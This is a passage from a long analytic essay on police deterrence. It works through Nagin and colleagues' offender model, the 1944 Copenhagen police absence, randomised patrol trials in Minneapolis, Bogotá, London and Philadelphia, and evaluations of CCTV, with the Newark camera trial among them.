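The officer has the larger effect in this comparison because quadrupling the risk is a bigger change than doubling the punishment. The formula multiplies *p* by *S*, so quadrupling either has the same effect, and the formula alone can't justify favouring certainty over severity. Nagin and colleagues base their case for certainty on reviews of the evidence, which found much stronger evidence that apprehension deters crime than that harsher punishment does. An officer can also raise the risk on a street by walking into it, which is a practical reason to favour certainty.

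A smaller increase in risk can do harm by leading to more arrests without preventing thefts. If occasional patrols raise *p* from 0.1 to 0.3, the thief still expects a profit of £30 and takes the bicycle, but the police are now three times as likely to arrest him. Nagin and colleagues list several ways patrols may fall short like this. Officers may drive through without getting out, keep to a timetable that offenders can learn, or arrest someone for a trivial offence and then spend a predictable time away from the street.

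### Expecting the theft to fail

The formula counts the whole of *G* however the theft turns out. Nagin and colleagues write that sentinels deter by making an offender doubt that he can complete the crime, but they fold this doubt into the risk of apprehension. An extension that is not in their paper gives it a separate term. Let *q* be the chance that the thief gets away with the bicycle. He now steals if

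*q* × *G* − *p* × *s* × *S* − *C* > *K*.

In the original example *q* was 1. Suppose a guard stands near the rack, and the thief expects to succeed only 4 times in 10 because the guard would get between him and the bicycle. Suppose also that he runs fast enough to keep *p* at 0.1. The expected gain falls to £40 and the profit to £10, so he walks away. With these numbers, he would walk away whenever his chance of success was below a half.

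| Situation | Expected gain | Expected punishment | Other costs | Profit | Does he steal (profit above £20)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street, *p* = 0.1 | £100 | £20 | £10 | £70 | Yes |
| Occasional patrols, *p* = 0.3 | £100 | £60 | £10 | £30 | Yes |
| Officer nearby, *p* = 0.4 | £100 | £80 | £10 | £10 | No |
| Quiet street, punishment doubled | £100 | £40 | £10 | £50 | Yes |
| Extension: guard at the rack, *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.4 | £40 | £20 | £10 | £10 | No |

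The extension separates two thoughts that might stop a thief, "they will catch me" and "it won't work". The College of Policing (2021), the professional body for police in England and Wales, also lists raising the chance of being caught and reducing opportunities as different ways to cut crime. The National Academies' *Proactive Policing* (2018) treats deterrence and reducing opportunities as separate mechanisms too, and adds a third, people's belief that the law and the police are legitimate.

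The difference matters when a city replaces an officer with a machine. A good camera raises *p* but leaves *q* at 1, because it can't stop anyone from riding off. A better lock lowers *q* and may not change *p*. An officer at the rack changes both, so their effects are hard to separate in data from real streets. The Hangzhou robot, which sends the police a file on riders who ignore it, can deter riders only by raising *p*.

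### Why arrest figures mislead

Police forces often judge themselves by the clearance rate, the share of known crimes for which they make an arrest. Nagin and colleagues use their model to show that this measure can fall when the police do better.

They start by noting that criminal opportunities differ in risk. A bank in a busy city centre is much riskier to rob than a rural shop late at night. Very safe opportunities are probably scarce, because owners protect valuable things and thieves soon take whatever lacks protection. To illustrate this, they suppose that the density of opportunities at risk *p* is (β + 1) × *p*^β, which rises with *p*. A higher β means fewer low-risk opportunities. Offenders take every opportunity with a risk up to *p*\*, so the share of opportunities that end in a crime is *p*\* raised to the power β + 1.

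With β = 2 and *p*\* = 0.4, offenders take 0.4³ = 0.064 of the opportunities, or 64 in every 1,000. The average risk among those 64 is 0.3, so the clearance rate is 30%. If the police find the targets with a risk between 0.3 and 0.4 and raise the risk at all of them above 0.4, only 27 crimes per 1,000 opportunities remain, a fall of more than half. But the remaining crimes are the hardest to solve, so the clearance rate drops to 22.5%, and a force that judged itself by arrests would wrongly conclude that it had got worse.

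Random patrol, which spreads officers across a city without regard to where crime happens, raises the risk a little everywhere. Nagin and colleagues represent this in the model as a higher β. Moving from β = 2 to β = 3 would also cut crime, to about 26 per 1,000, but it would mean protecting the whole city better, including the many targets that no thief would have touched. The targeted policy, by contrast, changes only 37 opportunities in 1,000.

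Nagin and colleagues give the example of a shop that cashes cheques next to a dark alley, where robbers wait for customers in the evening. If an officer walks past at that hour, a robber may give up and go home. Because no crime occurs, nobody records anything or gives the officer credit. They think this is one reason why police forces train officers to make arrests and reward them for it.

The single threshold is a simplification. Some offenders will take risks that others won't, so crime at a place doesn't suddenly stop at a particular level of patrol. In a version of the model where thresholds vary, crime falls gradually as police presence increases, and random patrol regains some value because it may deter cautious offenders from targets that bolder ones would still attack.

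### Seven months without police

On 19 September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark disbanded the Danish police. They arrested 1,967 officers and sent them to concentration camps in Germany, according to CPH Post (2014). Trolle, who worked in the prosecutor's office in Copenhagen, described what followed in *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months without Police", 1945).

Copenhagen had about 10 robberies in all of 1939 and about 10 a month in 1943. It had about 100 in November 1944 and 219 in February 1945, of which about 60 were political. Daily claims to theft insurers tripled, then settled at about double the 1943 level. Burglars stole two typewriters from a businessman and came back the next night for two more. When he asked the prosecutor's office for help, Trolle had to tell him to hire his own guard.

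Judges passed much harsher sentences on the few offenders who came before them, with little effect. Trolle concluded that a good chance of detection restrains criminals more than a heavy sentence they will probably escape. The thief in the example reasons the same way on a quiet street when the courts double the punishment.

Not all the increase came from the loss of the police. Trolle noted that the war had put guns in many hands and made people poorer, and that the Germans bought stolen goods and gave some protection to criminals who worked for them. Robberies kept rising for months after an untrained municipal watch began to patrol Copenhagen in late October, then fell by more than half between February and April, although there were still no police.

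Embezzlement and most kinds of fraud didn't seem to rise. Nagin and colleagues see this as a sign that robbery rates depend heavily on visible police and fraud rates much less. Trolle instead thought that crime rose where offenders could hope to stay unknown, whereas an embezzler's victim usually knows who took the money. On this view, crime rose partly because the Danes had lost the police who investigated crimes, as well as those who kept watch.

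Two other details support Trolle. Insurance fraud probably rose a great deal, since many people seem to have reported thefts that never happened. Reports of lost ration coupons rose sixfold within a month, because the authorities could no longer fine people who claimed to have lost them. Officers on the street had never prevented these offences, so the deterrent that disappeared was the risk of a later penalty. The Danish case can't show how much each police role had contributed, because it removed both the officers on the street and the risk of a later penalty at once.

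Much of daily life went on as before. Drivers kept to the traffic rules, and shops closed on time. Trolle thought this was because people generally respected order and disliked being seen as the sort who would exploit the situation. Murders with no political motive didn't noticeably increase, nor did hospital admissions after rape.

### Patrols across large areas

Researchers in Kansas City tested random patrol in the early 1970s by comparing beats with extra patrols ("proactive" beats), beats with the usual patrols, and "reactive" beats, where officers were supposed to come only when someone called. They reported in 1974 that the level of patrol made no difference to crime, and many people took this to mean that police presence doesn't matter.

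The experiment was too weak for that conclusion. Officers didn't keep to the plan in the reactive beats, and many kinds of crime were too rare for a comparison of a few beats to detect a moderate change. Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?*, found the original crime records and reanalysed them. They left out the reactive beats and grouped offences into broad categories to get larger numbers. The results were not clear-cut but pointed to modest reductions in crime, about half the size of those in studies of hot spots, the small places where offences concentrate.

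*Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?* (Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues, 2024) pooled 17 studies of patrol across whole beats, precincts or cities. Crime fell by 6% when the analysis used one main outcome from each study and by 9% when it used all the outcomes, but only the 9% was statistically significant. More patrol was associated with larger reductions, as expected from the model with varying thresholds. Property and violent crime fell, while drug and disorder offences rose slightly, though not significantly. Police mostly learn of drug offences by looking for them, so extra officers may simply have recorded more.

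### Patrols at hot spots

Crime is so concentrated that patrols don't need to cover a whole city. In Bogotá, 2% of the streets accounted for all the murders and a quarter of other reported crimes between 2012 and 2015. In 1995 Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd published their randomised trial in Minneapolis, the first to test sending police to such places. Patrol time roughly doubled, to about three hours a day, at the 55 hot spots randomly chosen for more police. Calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with the other hot spots, and calls about disorder fell by more.

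If officers prevented only the offences that would have happened in front of them, and offences were spread evenly over the day, an extra hour and a half of patrol, about 6% of a day, would cut crime by about 6%. A larger effect means that officers were there during the hours with the most crime or that some of the effect outlasted their visits. Later experiments on the London Underground and in Philadelphia examined the second possibility. The calls are an imperfect measure of crime, because someone who can speak to an officer on the corner has less need to telephone.

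A 2012 review by Anthony Braga and two colleagues covered 25 tests of hot-spot policing from 19 studies, and 20 of the tests found significant reductions in crime. The reviewers also found that benefits spread to nearby streets more often than crime moved there. But a count of successes doesn't show how large the effects are, and the typical study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. If a patrol pushes a few thefts into each of a hundred surrounding streets, a study that small will probably miss them.

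After a terrorist attack in Buenos Aires in 1994, police stood guard around the clock on blocks that the government thought might be the next targets. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky used this to study the effect of police on ordinary crime. Police are usually sent where crime is high, which makes their effect hard to measure, but these guards were placed according to the risk of terrorism. Car thefts fell on the guarded blocks, and the study found no sign that thieves had moved to other streets. Few cities could afford a constant guard on every high-crime corner, so the study is better evidence of what constant presence can do than of what ordinary patrols achieve.

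### The Bogotá trial

The largest test had less encouraging results. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial run with the city of Bogotá on 1,919 streets with crime problems, each a stretch between two junctions. The trial randomly assigned 756 of these streets to extra policing for eight months in 2016. Pairs of officers, mostly on motorbikes, were to make at least six more 15-minute visits a day. GPS trackers in their handheld computers showed that these streets received 77 more minutes of patrol a day than the other streets in the trial, which received 92. Some streets also got better lighting and rubbish collection.

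To look for displacement, the researchers compared streets within 250 metres of a treated street with streets farther away. They used police records for about 78,000 nearby streets. Because victims in Bogotá report only about a fifth of crimes, they also surveyed about 24,000 residents.

The two programmes together prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets in eight months, though this could easily be chance. Crime seemed to rise slightly on nearby streets, and there were so many of them that the best estimate was a citywide increase of about 800 reported crimes, or 2%. The true change may have been zero, but a large fall is unlikely. In the version published in 2021, Blattman and colleagues ruled out a total reduction of more than 2%.

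Across the city, property crimes rose by an estimated 990 and violent crimes fell by about 177. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who still wants money will look for it on another street, while a man who is stopped from hitting someone in an argument may calm down. The mayor's office estimated that 81% of the city's murders in 2015 grew out of fights. The idea that offenders with a lasting motive go elsewhere fits research they cite from India, where drunk drivers took other roads when police set up checkpoints.

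The model of Nagin and colleagues leaves out displacement. In it, offenders take every opportunity that is safe enough, so removing one always prevents a crime. But a real thief may want only two phones a night and have hundreds of people to steal from, so he can still get both if police protect one street. Displacement therefore depends on how many other easy targets offenders have, and Bogotá may have had plenty.

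The patrols may also have been too infrequent. Officers were on a treated street for about 12% of the day, compared with 6% on the others, so a thief who looked around first would usually have seen no officer. The effect seemed larger on the streets with the most crime, where reported crime fell by about 25%, but this too could have been due to chance. The Minneapolis study increased patrols by a similar amount and found a clearer benefit, but it covered far fewer places, too few to detect displacement as small as Bogotá's.

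### Do people know the risk?

Pickett and Roche (2016), in *Arrested Development*, dispute an earlier step in the model. For a city to deter crime by changing its policing, people's beliefs about risk must follow the real risk, and people must act on those beliefs. Pickett and Roche argue that several studies have tested for the link between beliefs and real risk and that none has found it.

One of these studies, *Does increasing police strength deter more crime?*, by the criminologist Gary Kleck and a co-author, compared the number of officers per head in a county with residents' estimates of the risk of arrest. It found no relationship. The survey covered 1,500 adults in 54 large urban counties, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Gary Kleck*, and if anything, people in counties with many police thought arrest slightly less likely. Pickett and Roche suspect that such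 beliefs are partly gut feelings, and want cities to hold off on the model's recommendations until researchers know where the beliefs come from.

Several criminologists replied in the same issue of the journal. Pogarsky and Loughran (2016), in *The Policy-to-Perceptions Link in Deterrence*, object to another measure in these studies, the county's clearance rate, which they think gives researchers no information about deterrence. This agrees with the model, in which the clearance rate can fall as the streets become safer. Braga and Apel (2016), in *And We Wonder Why Criminology Is Sometimes Considered Irrelevant*, call the studies few and seriously flawed, and contrast them with a much larger number of controlled evaluations in which targeted policing reduced crime. They also think it irresponsible to ask police departments to wait while academics settle a theoretical dispute.

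The evaluations only partly resolve the objection, because they can show that crime fell where police went but not that it fell because offenders thought arrest more likely. However, a resident's guess about arrests in the county has little to do with how a burglar chooses a house. Burglars look for an open door, an alley at the back or a neighbour at the window, and they can see a patrol car without knowing how many officers the county employs. The survey is better evidence against hiring more police and spreading them thinly than against putting officers where offenders will see them.

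The extension with *q* weakens the objection further. A thief who sees a guard beside the bicycle can expect the theft to fail without having any opinion about arrest rates. This applies only if he sees the guard, and Pickett and Roche would be right to ask whether a guard who left an hour ago still affects him.

Most of the wider evidence now indicates that police reduce crime. The effects are probably modest, but no more so than those of almost anything else the justice system tries (Cullen and Pratt, 2016, *Toward a Theory of Police Effects*).

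### Offences that presence does not touch

A sentinel can prevent an offence only if it happens in a specific place and looks like an offence to someone standing there. Embezzlement meets neither condition. An embezzler changes figures at his own desk, and an officer beside him would see a man doing his job. The same is true of insurance fraud and false claims for ration coupons, which rose in Copenhagen when the fines stopped.

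A higher *p* can still deter these offences. Someone has to compare the claim with the records, find the mismatch and make sure a penalty follows, but nobody has to be on the spot to do this. Software that already handles the accounts or claims is much better placed than a patrol to notice such a breach. It could also lower *q* by refusing a payment, which is the closest equivalent here to a guard beside the bicycle.

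## Moving patrols and the effect that remains after they leave

A moving patrol can deter crime on streets it has left, because a thief there may not know where the officer is or when he will come back. Criminologists call this residual deterrence. Each place on the route has no officer for most of the day, so even a weak effect during those hours could prevent more crime than a strong one during the visits.

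### What a thief risks when no officer is in sight

Suppose an officer visits a station platform four times between 3 p.m. and 10 p.m., at random moments. The chance that he turns up at least once during an offence that lasts *t* hours is

1 − e^(−λ*t*),

where λ is the number of visits per hour, here 4/7. A pickpocket who needs five minutes runs a risk of about 5%. A man who drinks and shouts on the platform for two hours runs a risk of about 68%.

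The bicycle thief in the earlier example would accept a risk of up to 35%. A pickpocket with the same limit would go ahead if he knew the true odds, while the drinker would go elsewhere. Patrols that come and go should therefore work better against offences that take a long time. They can deter quick thefts only if thieves overestimate the risk.

If the officer keeps to a timetable, however, a pickpocket who has learned it can wait for the officer to leave and then steal without risk until the next visit.

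### How long a visit should last

The criminologist Christopher Koper studied the effect that remains after patrols leave in 1995, using data from the Minneapolis trial of hot-spot patrols. Observers had recorded police visits and disorderly or criminal behaviour at 100 hot spots. Koper analysed the time from a police visit to the next disturbance with survival models, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment.

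The Police Foundation (2015), an American research organisation, reported that the chance of crime or disorder in the next 30 minutes was 15% after a patrol car drove through an area and 4% after a stop of 10 to 16 minutes. A stop had to last about 10 minutes to do clearly better than a drive-through, and staying beyond about 15 minutes brought diminishing returns.

The Police Foundation advises officers to visit each hot spot for 10 to 16 minutes at least every two hours, at irregular times. But its figures cover only the first half hour after a visit, so they don't show that the effect lasts until the next one. Officers may also have chosen how long to stay. If they stayed longer at corners that were already quiet, those corners might have remained quiet without them.

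Random assignment avoids that problem. In *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, Barnes, Williams and colleagues randomly chose which of 15 hot spots received patrols each day for 248 days. They found that the police got the most out of the residual effect by staying away for four days after the last patrol day, far longer than Koper's half hour. The exact figure may be partly due to chance, as is often the case when one experiment compares several intervals and picks the best.

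### The London Underground trial

Police did not regularly patrol the platforms of the London Underground until 2011. This allowed Ariel, Sherman and Newton (2020), in *Testing hot-spots police patrols against no-treatment controls*, to compare platforms that had patrols with platforms that had none. They selected 115 of the platforms with the most crime and randomly chose 57 for patrols. For 26 weeks, uniformed officers made four 15-minute visits a day to each of the 57, from Wednesday to Saturday between 3 p.m. and 10 p.m., the busiest period for crime. After each visit, the officers took a train to the next platform on their list.

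The officers' job was to be seen and to talk to passengers, not to investigate particular crimes. Platforms suit a test of patrols because walls separate most of them, so people on the westbound side can't see an officer on the eastbound side, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes.

The paper reports 23,272 police arrivals, but that seems to be the number planned. *Operation “BECK”* (Ariel and Sherman, 2012), an early presentation of the results, reported 20,237 completed visits, so officers missed about one in eight planned visits.

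During the London Underground trial, people made 2,817 calls to the police from the patrolled platforms, 21% fewer than the 3,549 from the others, according to the University of Cambridge. Reported crimes fell from 88 to 63 on the patrolled platforms and rose from 64 to 74 on the rest. Ariel and his colleagues report that 97% of the measured effect occurred when the police were absent, a result they call the "London Underground paradox".

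With four 15-minute visits on four days a week, officers were present for 4 hours out of 168, or 2.4% of the week. If the patrols had reduced calls equally at every hour, 97.6% of the reduction would have come while officers were away. The 97% figure is therefore not evidence that officers deter more when they are absent.

The researchers divided the week into patrol days and other days, and each day into patrol hours and other hours, so they didn't measure absence minute by minute. "Present" appears to mean the whole 28-hour patrol period, although officers stood on any one platform for only one hour in seven of that period. *Policing Hot Spots in London*, a set of slides by Ariel, Sherman and Newton, shows a similar split of 6% and 94%. The 6% is 42 incidents prevented on platforms during the patrol period, and the 94% is 690 prevented at "all other times and places". The slides describe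 these as crimes, but they appear to be calls, because they add up to 732, exactly the difference between 3,549 calls and 2,817. The 690 also combines other hours with other places, such as parts of the station that officers never patrolled.

According to the University of Cambridge, patrols were most effective in the periods when officers were scheduled, but these periods were too short to contribute much to the total crime prevented. Sherman's remark that patrols may prevent more crime when absent than when present can be true of the total even if patrols prevent more crime per hour when present.

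Better evidence of residual deterrence comes from comparing the four parts of the week.

| Part of the week | Calls to police | Reported crime |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol days, patrol hours | Significant fall | No significant change |
| Patrol days, other hours | Significant fall | Significant fall |
| Other days, same hours as patrols | Significant fall | No significant change |
| Other days, other hours | Significant fall | No significant change |

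Calls fell in all four parts of the data, even on days when no officer came. Reported crime fell significantly in only one part, although this was a period without officers. There were only 63 crimes on 57 platforms in six months, too few to detect moderate changes in a single part. The CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary by an American centre for research on policing, says that reported crime fell in all four.

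A difference that appears at all hours could also predate the patrols, and part of it probably does. CrimeSolutions reports 2,834 calls for the patrolled group and 3,218 for the other in the same months a year earlier. If these counts cover the same places as the later ones, calls hardly changed in the patrolled group and rose by 10% in the other. The patrols would then have cut calls by about 10%, not 21%. The researchers' statistical models adjust for the starting level and still show a significant fall, so the patrols probably had some effect.

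Ariel and Sherman's first results are consistent with patrols reducing long offences, such as disorder, more than short ones, such as theft. Patrolled platforms had 247 incidents of disorder against 384 on the others, or 36% fewer. They had 501 thefts against 544, or only 8% fewer. The smaller difference for theft doesn't fit Sherman's suggestion that pickpockets and other professional thieves might be especially sensitive to police presence. These figures are only a hint, because they don't adjust for earlier differences between the groups.

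Ariel and colleagues describe their effect as six times the average in the leading review of hot-spot trials. They attribute this to their control group, which received no patrols. In Minneapolis, by contrast, officers were present 14.9% of the time at the treated hot spots and 7.5% at the others, so the trial could measure only the benefit of doubling an existing patrol. The argument is sound, but the amount of patrol doesn't fully explain the size of the effect. In the slides, treated places in a Sacramento trial received three times as much patrol as the controls, yet the effect was half that of a trial in Peterborough, where the ratio was 2.3.

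### Bus stops and bus routes

Ariel and Partridge (2017), in *Predictable Policing*, report a trial that seemed to make crime worse. They randomly chose 51 of 102 London bus stops with many incidents. Pairs of officers were to visit each chosen stop for 15 minutes, three times each weekday, for six months. The officers followed a rigid plan and travelled by bus.

Bus drivers reported 37% fewer incidents within 50 metres of the patrolled stops during patrol hours than at the other stops. But victims reported 25% more crime within 50 metres, 23% more between 50 and 100 metres, and 11% more in the next ring out. CrimeSolutions treats the rise within 50 metres as statistically insignificant but the other two as significant, and rates the programme as having negative effects.

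Ariel and Partridge blame predictability. An offender only had to watch the officers board a bus to know they had left. Where police roam a wider area, he has to guess whether they are nearby, so it makes sense to hold off if they have been around. Ariel and Partridge acknowledge that they have no evidence from offenders. They also had no group of stops with irregular visits, which would have tested the idea directly.

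The contrast with the Underground is also weaker than this explanation requires. Officers there also left by public transport after 15 minutes, in view of anyone on the platform. They had instructions to vary the order of their visits, but *Operation Beck*, the plan Ariel and Sherman registered for the trial, had each patrol visit its platforms from A to E and then back from E to A, twice a day. Under that plan, officers would visit platform C about every 100 minutes. An attentive thief could have learned this schedule, yet the trial still found fewer calls.

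Another possible explanation for the result at the bus stops is that the officers spent less time there than planned. Their GPS trackers sent a signal every five minutes, and the paper's 23,280 "visits" are exactly its 116,400 minutes divided by five, so each "visit" appears to be a single signal. If so, the paper's average visit of 19 minutes is actually the average total time spent at a stop in a day, compared with the planned 45 minutes.

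The patrols may not have increased crime at all. Ariel and Partridge count 4,227 crimes around the patrolled stops during the trial and 3,962 around the others, and attribute the extra 265 to the patrols. But their figures for the same months of the previous year are 4,002 and 3,726, a gap of 276, so total crime grew by about 6% in both groups. Their statistical model, which adjusts each stop for its earlier level, does show a larger increase around the patrolled stops. The safest conclusion is that the patrols didn't reduce the crimes that victims reported.

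*Reducing Crime on London Buses* (2025) reports a later trial that put officers on the buses themselves. The trial randomly assigned 556 stretches of bus route with a lot of serious crime to either visible patrols on board or standard policing. Both the number of crimes and their total harm, a measure that gives serious crimes more weight, fell significantly on the patrolled stretches, most of all in the morning. These patrols may have been harder to predict, because passengers waiting for a bus can't easily tell whether the next one will have an officer on it. They also put officers beside passengers, not just at the stop. The trial compared patrols with standard policing, so it can't separate these two advantages.

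### Philadelphia and the fading of an effect

In the summer of 2009, Philadelphia police sent new recruits to patrol small areas with a lot of street violence on foot, each with about 1.3 miles of streets. Ratcliffe, Taniguchi and colleagues (2011), in *The Philadelphia Foot Patrol Experiment*, ranked 120 such areas by past violence, paired each with its neighbour in the ranking, and randomly chose one of each pair to be patrolled. Officers worked in twos from 10 a.m. to 2 a.m., Tuesday to Saturday, which is 80 hours a week, compared with 4 on an Underground platform.

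Violent crimes in the patrolled areas fell from 359 in the three months before the patrols to 306 in the first three months of patrols, while those in the other areas rose from 296 to 327. Ratcliffe and colleagues calculate a relative reduction of 23%. If violent crime in the patrolled areas had risen at the same rate as in the others, there would have been about 397 crimes, so the patrols prevented about 90. After allowing for displacement, the researchers estimate a net reduction of 53, which implies that about 37 crimes moved to nearby streets.

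After the researchers adjusted for starting levels of violence, the patrols had no significant effect across all 120 areas, but they did in the most violent 40%. In an area that had 11 violent crimes in the three months before, the model predicts about 6 with patrols and 10 without. On the Underground, the difference was smallest where crime was highest. In the first results, the patrolled platforms had only 9% fewer calls each than the others in the group with the most crime, compared with 37% fewer in the middle group and 28% fewer in the lowest. The Underground researchers had fixed these groups before the trial, but the counts don't adjust for earlier differences between the platforms. Ratcliffe and colleagues found the pattern in the 120 areas by exploring the data afterwards, so it may be partly due to chance. Because the two results conflict, neither is a sure guide to where to send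 patrols.

Sorg, Haberman and colleagues (2013), in *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots*, followed the same areas for longer. They used Sherman's terms "initial deterrence decay" for the weakening of an effect while patrols are still running and "residual deterrence decay" for its weakening after they stop. Sherman explained the first by suggesting that offenders overestimate the risk when police suddenly appear, then learn from experience that they can often get away with crime.

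Sorg and colleagues found that the effect of patrols weakened while they were still running in areas that had them for 22 weeks, but not in areas that had them for 12. The long patrols began in March and the short ones in July, so the two sets of patrols differed in season as well as length. Neither set of areas kept any benefit over the control areas once the experiment ended, even though some commanders left a few officers on foot afterwards, which should have helped to preserve an effect.

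The crime that had moved to nearby streets also faded in the three months after the patrols. Sorg and colleagues think it is plausible that offenders who had left during the summer came back once the officers were gone. If so, the patrols moved some offenders temporarily but did not change their habits.

This result can be reconciled with the Underground, where calls fell on days without patrols, if residual deterrence comes mainly from expecting the police to return rather than from remembering that they were there. The Underground programme was still running on those days, so someone on the platform on a Monday might have seen officers on Saturday and expected them again on Wednesday. In Philadelphia, the researchers looked for an effect after most of the officers had gone for good.

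### When the effect should last

If people are deterred because they expect a patrol to return, the effect can last only if they notice the visits, they cannot predict the next one, and offenders face consequences often enough to make the threat believable.

Koper's results suggest that a car driving past doesn't meet the first condition. Irregular visits are hard to arrange because somebody has to plan them and check that they happen. On the Underground, the checking took two and a half sergeants' full working time for six months. Software could draw up a new random timetable every morning at almost no cost, and a machine would have no reason to skip a visit. The Hangzhou robots make little use of this advantage because their positions are preset, but they are still harder to avoid than a fixed roadside camera.

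Patrols need to act because of how people learn. In the helmet example, a rider wears his helmet if he thinks the chance of a fine is above 1 in 15, or 6.7%. A robot now starts to patrol his junction. He thinks there is a 50% chance that it is backed by an officer who fines one bareheaded rider in five on the spot, and a 50% chance that it does nothing. He therefore estimates the chance of a fine at half of 20%, or 10%, and wears the helmet.

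Then he sees other riders without helmets pass the robot, and nobody fines them. Each of these riders is certain to go unfined if the robot does nothing, and has an 80% chance of going unfined if there is an officer behind it. Each unfined rider he sees therefore lowers the odds that there is an officer behind the robot by a fifth.

| Bareheaded riders he has seen go unpunished | His belief that the robot can lead to a fine | His estimate of the risk | Does he wear the helmet? |
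|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0% | Yes |
| 1 | 44% | 8.9% | Yes |
| 2 | 39% | 7.8% | Yes |
| 3 | 34% | 6.8% | Yes, just |
| 4 | 29% | 5.8% | No |

Seeing four bareheaded riders go unfined is enough to end the patrol's effect on a rider. If he sees one fine, he knows the threat is real, and his estimate of the risk rises to 20%. In the long run his estimate should approach the true rate, so the patrol has to lead to a fine for at least one bareheaded rider in 15 to keep its effect. A lower rate works only while riders overestimate the risk.

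The effect would fade more slowly where few people see the same patrol twice. A bluff may last longer on a platform with a changing crowd of passengers than on a few streets in Philadelphia, where the same people meet the same officers every day. Riders also learn more from seeing someone else fined than from fines sent by post. When a rider ignores three reminders from the Hangzhou robot, it sends a file on him to an officer out of sight. Even if he is then fined, the other riders at the junction only see him ignore the reminders and ride away.

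## Cameras that record but cannot step in

A street camera depends on people elsewhere even more than the Hangzhou robot does, because it can't speak to anyone. If it films a fight, a person or a program must notice it and decide to report it, a dispatcher must send a car, and the car must arrive before everyone has gone.

### Where the signal stops

Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2014) report in *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol* that Newark, New Jersey, began installing cameras in 2007 and eventually had 146. Two operators worked each shift, so each had 73 cameras to watch. An operator who saw an offence entered it in the same computer system as emergency calls, where it waited until dispatchers had dealt with more urgent calls.

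The operators detected few offences, and fewer as the system grew. In the first 19 weeks, they detected about 27 incidents a week, and the police acted on about 9. Once the city had all 146 cameras, the total fell to about 2 a week, and the police acted on about 1. The growing number of screens is one likely reason, and the operators may also have lost enthusiasm.

Operators also didn't report some of the things they saw. One said she hadn't reported an incident "because by the time the radio car gets there they'll be long gone." In Oslo, operators stopped reporting street drug deals because the police cared more about catching traffickers.

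The chance that a camera brings an officer in time is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator has a 20% chance of noticing a fight and a 50% chance of reporting it if she does, and that a car then has a 25% chance of arriving in time. An officer would arrive in time for 2.5% of fights, or one in 40.

Offenders seem to know that cameras can't step in. When Martin Gill and Karryn Loveday interviewed prisoners, most didn't regard cameras as a serious threat and worried more about the police who might respond. Prisoners whom the police had caught through footage took cameras more seriously. The sample is skewed, though, because anyone cameras had deterred wouldn't be in prison for the offence.

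### Forty years of evaluations

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) pooled 40 years of research on public cameras. Across its 76 studies, crime fell by 13% in places with cameras compared with places without, according to the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*. Three of the studies found a significant increase in crime, and the effect varied greatly with the setting.

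| Setting | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 8 | 37% less crime |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% less crime |
| Town and city centres | 33 | No significant effect overall |
| Housing complexes | 10 | Significant reductions in 2 studies |
| Public transport | 4 | No significant effect in any study |

Drug offences fell by 20%, though that figure comes from only six studies, and vehicle and property crime each fell by 14%. Violence and disorder didn't fall significantly, perhaps because a man in a drunken argument has less time than a car thief to look for a camera and think about it.

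Cameras rarely pushed crime elsewhere. Of the 50 studies that looked at neighbouring areas, 6 found that crime had moved there and 15 found that the benefits had spread there, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*.

The review also compared active monitoring, in which operators watch live and can get somebody to respond, with passive monitoring. Crime fell by 15% under the active schemes, while the passive schemes had no significant effect. This fits the idea that cameras need someone watching to reduce crime, but doesn't prove it. A city that pays for live operators may also spend more on police and lighting, and the lack of a significant effect doesn't show that passive cameras do nothing.

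Piza and Caplan's team point out that every car-park scheme in the earlier reviews combined cameras with other measures such as better lighting, fencing and security guards. Across all settings, schemes that added several other measures cut crime by 34%, while cameras alone, or with one other measure, had no significant effect. The guards, who were physically present, may therefore explain some of the fall in car-park crime.

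### The Newark trial

The Newark researchers ran a randomised trial to find out what a quick response adds. They grouped neighbouring cameras into 38 small areas, paired areas with similar levels of crime, and randomly chose one from each pair. An extra operator watched only these 19 areas. When she saw something, she radioed two patrol cars that had no other duties, so her reports never joined the queue.

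The plan was to do this from 8 p.m. to midnight, Wednesday to Saturday, for 11 weeks in the summer of 2011. That would make 44 evenings, but the grant paid for only 20 and budget cuts kept the police from adding more, so the effort may have been less than half of what was planned.

The officers drove unmarked cars and patrolled a wide area to avoid adding visible police to the streets under the cameras. The trial therefore tested quick arrival, which is only one part of what an officer on the corner provides.

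The operator reported 74 incidents, compared with 4 in the same areas and season a year earlier. Officers acted on 64 of the 74 and made 39 arrests. The table shows calls to the police during the operation's hours in the previous year and during the trial.

| Type of call | Areas with the extra operator | Blocks around them | Comparison areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 40 → 25 | 41 → 48 | 21 → 34 |
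| Disorder | 40 → 45 | 72 → 203 | 22 → 48 |
| Drugs | 17 → 41 | Not calculated | 21 → 44 |

After adjusting for earlier levels, Piza and colleagues estimate that violence was 48% lower and disorder 49% lower in the watched areas than in the comparison areas. But the disorder may have moved to the surrounding blocks. If calls about disorder had grown at the same rate as in the comparison areas, there would have been about 87 in the watched areas and about 157 in the surrounding blocks. There were about 45 in the watched areas (42 fewer) and 203 in the surrounding blocks (46 more), so the differences roughly cancel out.

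The same method gives a better result for violence, with about 40 fewer calls than expected in the watched areas and 18 fewer around them. However, both estimates depend on the rise from 21 to 34 calls in the comparison areas. If calls there had stayed at 21, the estimated reduction in the watched areas would drop from 40 to 15, and the surrounding blocks would show a small increase.

Over the full 11 weeks, counting all hours of the day, disorder was 41% lower and the benefit spread to nearby blocks. Violence was 22% lower, which could easily be chance. Piza and colleagues used a lenient significance threshold, .10 rather than .05, because they had so few areas. They calculated that the trial had only about a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

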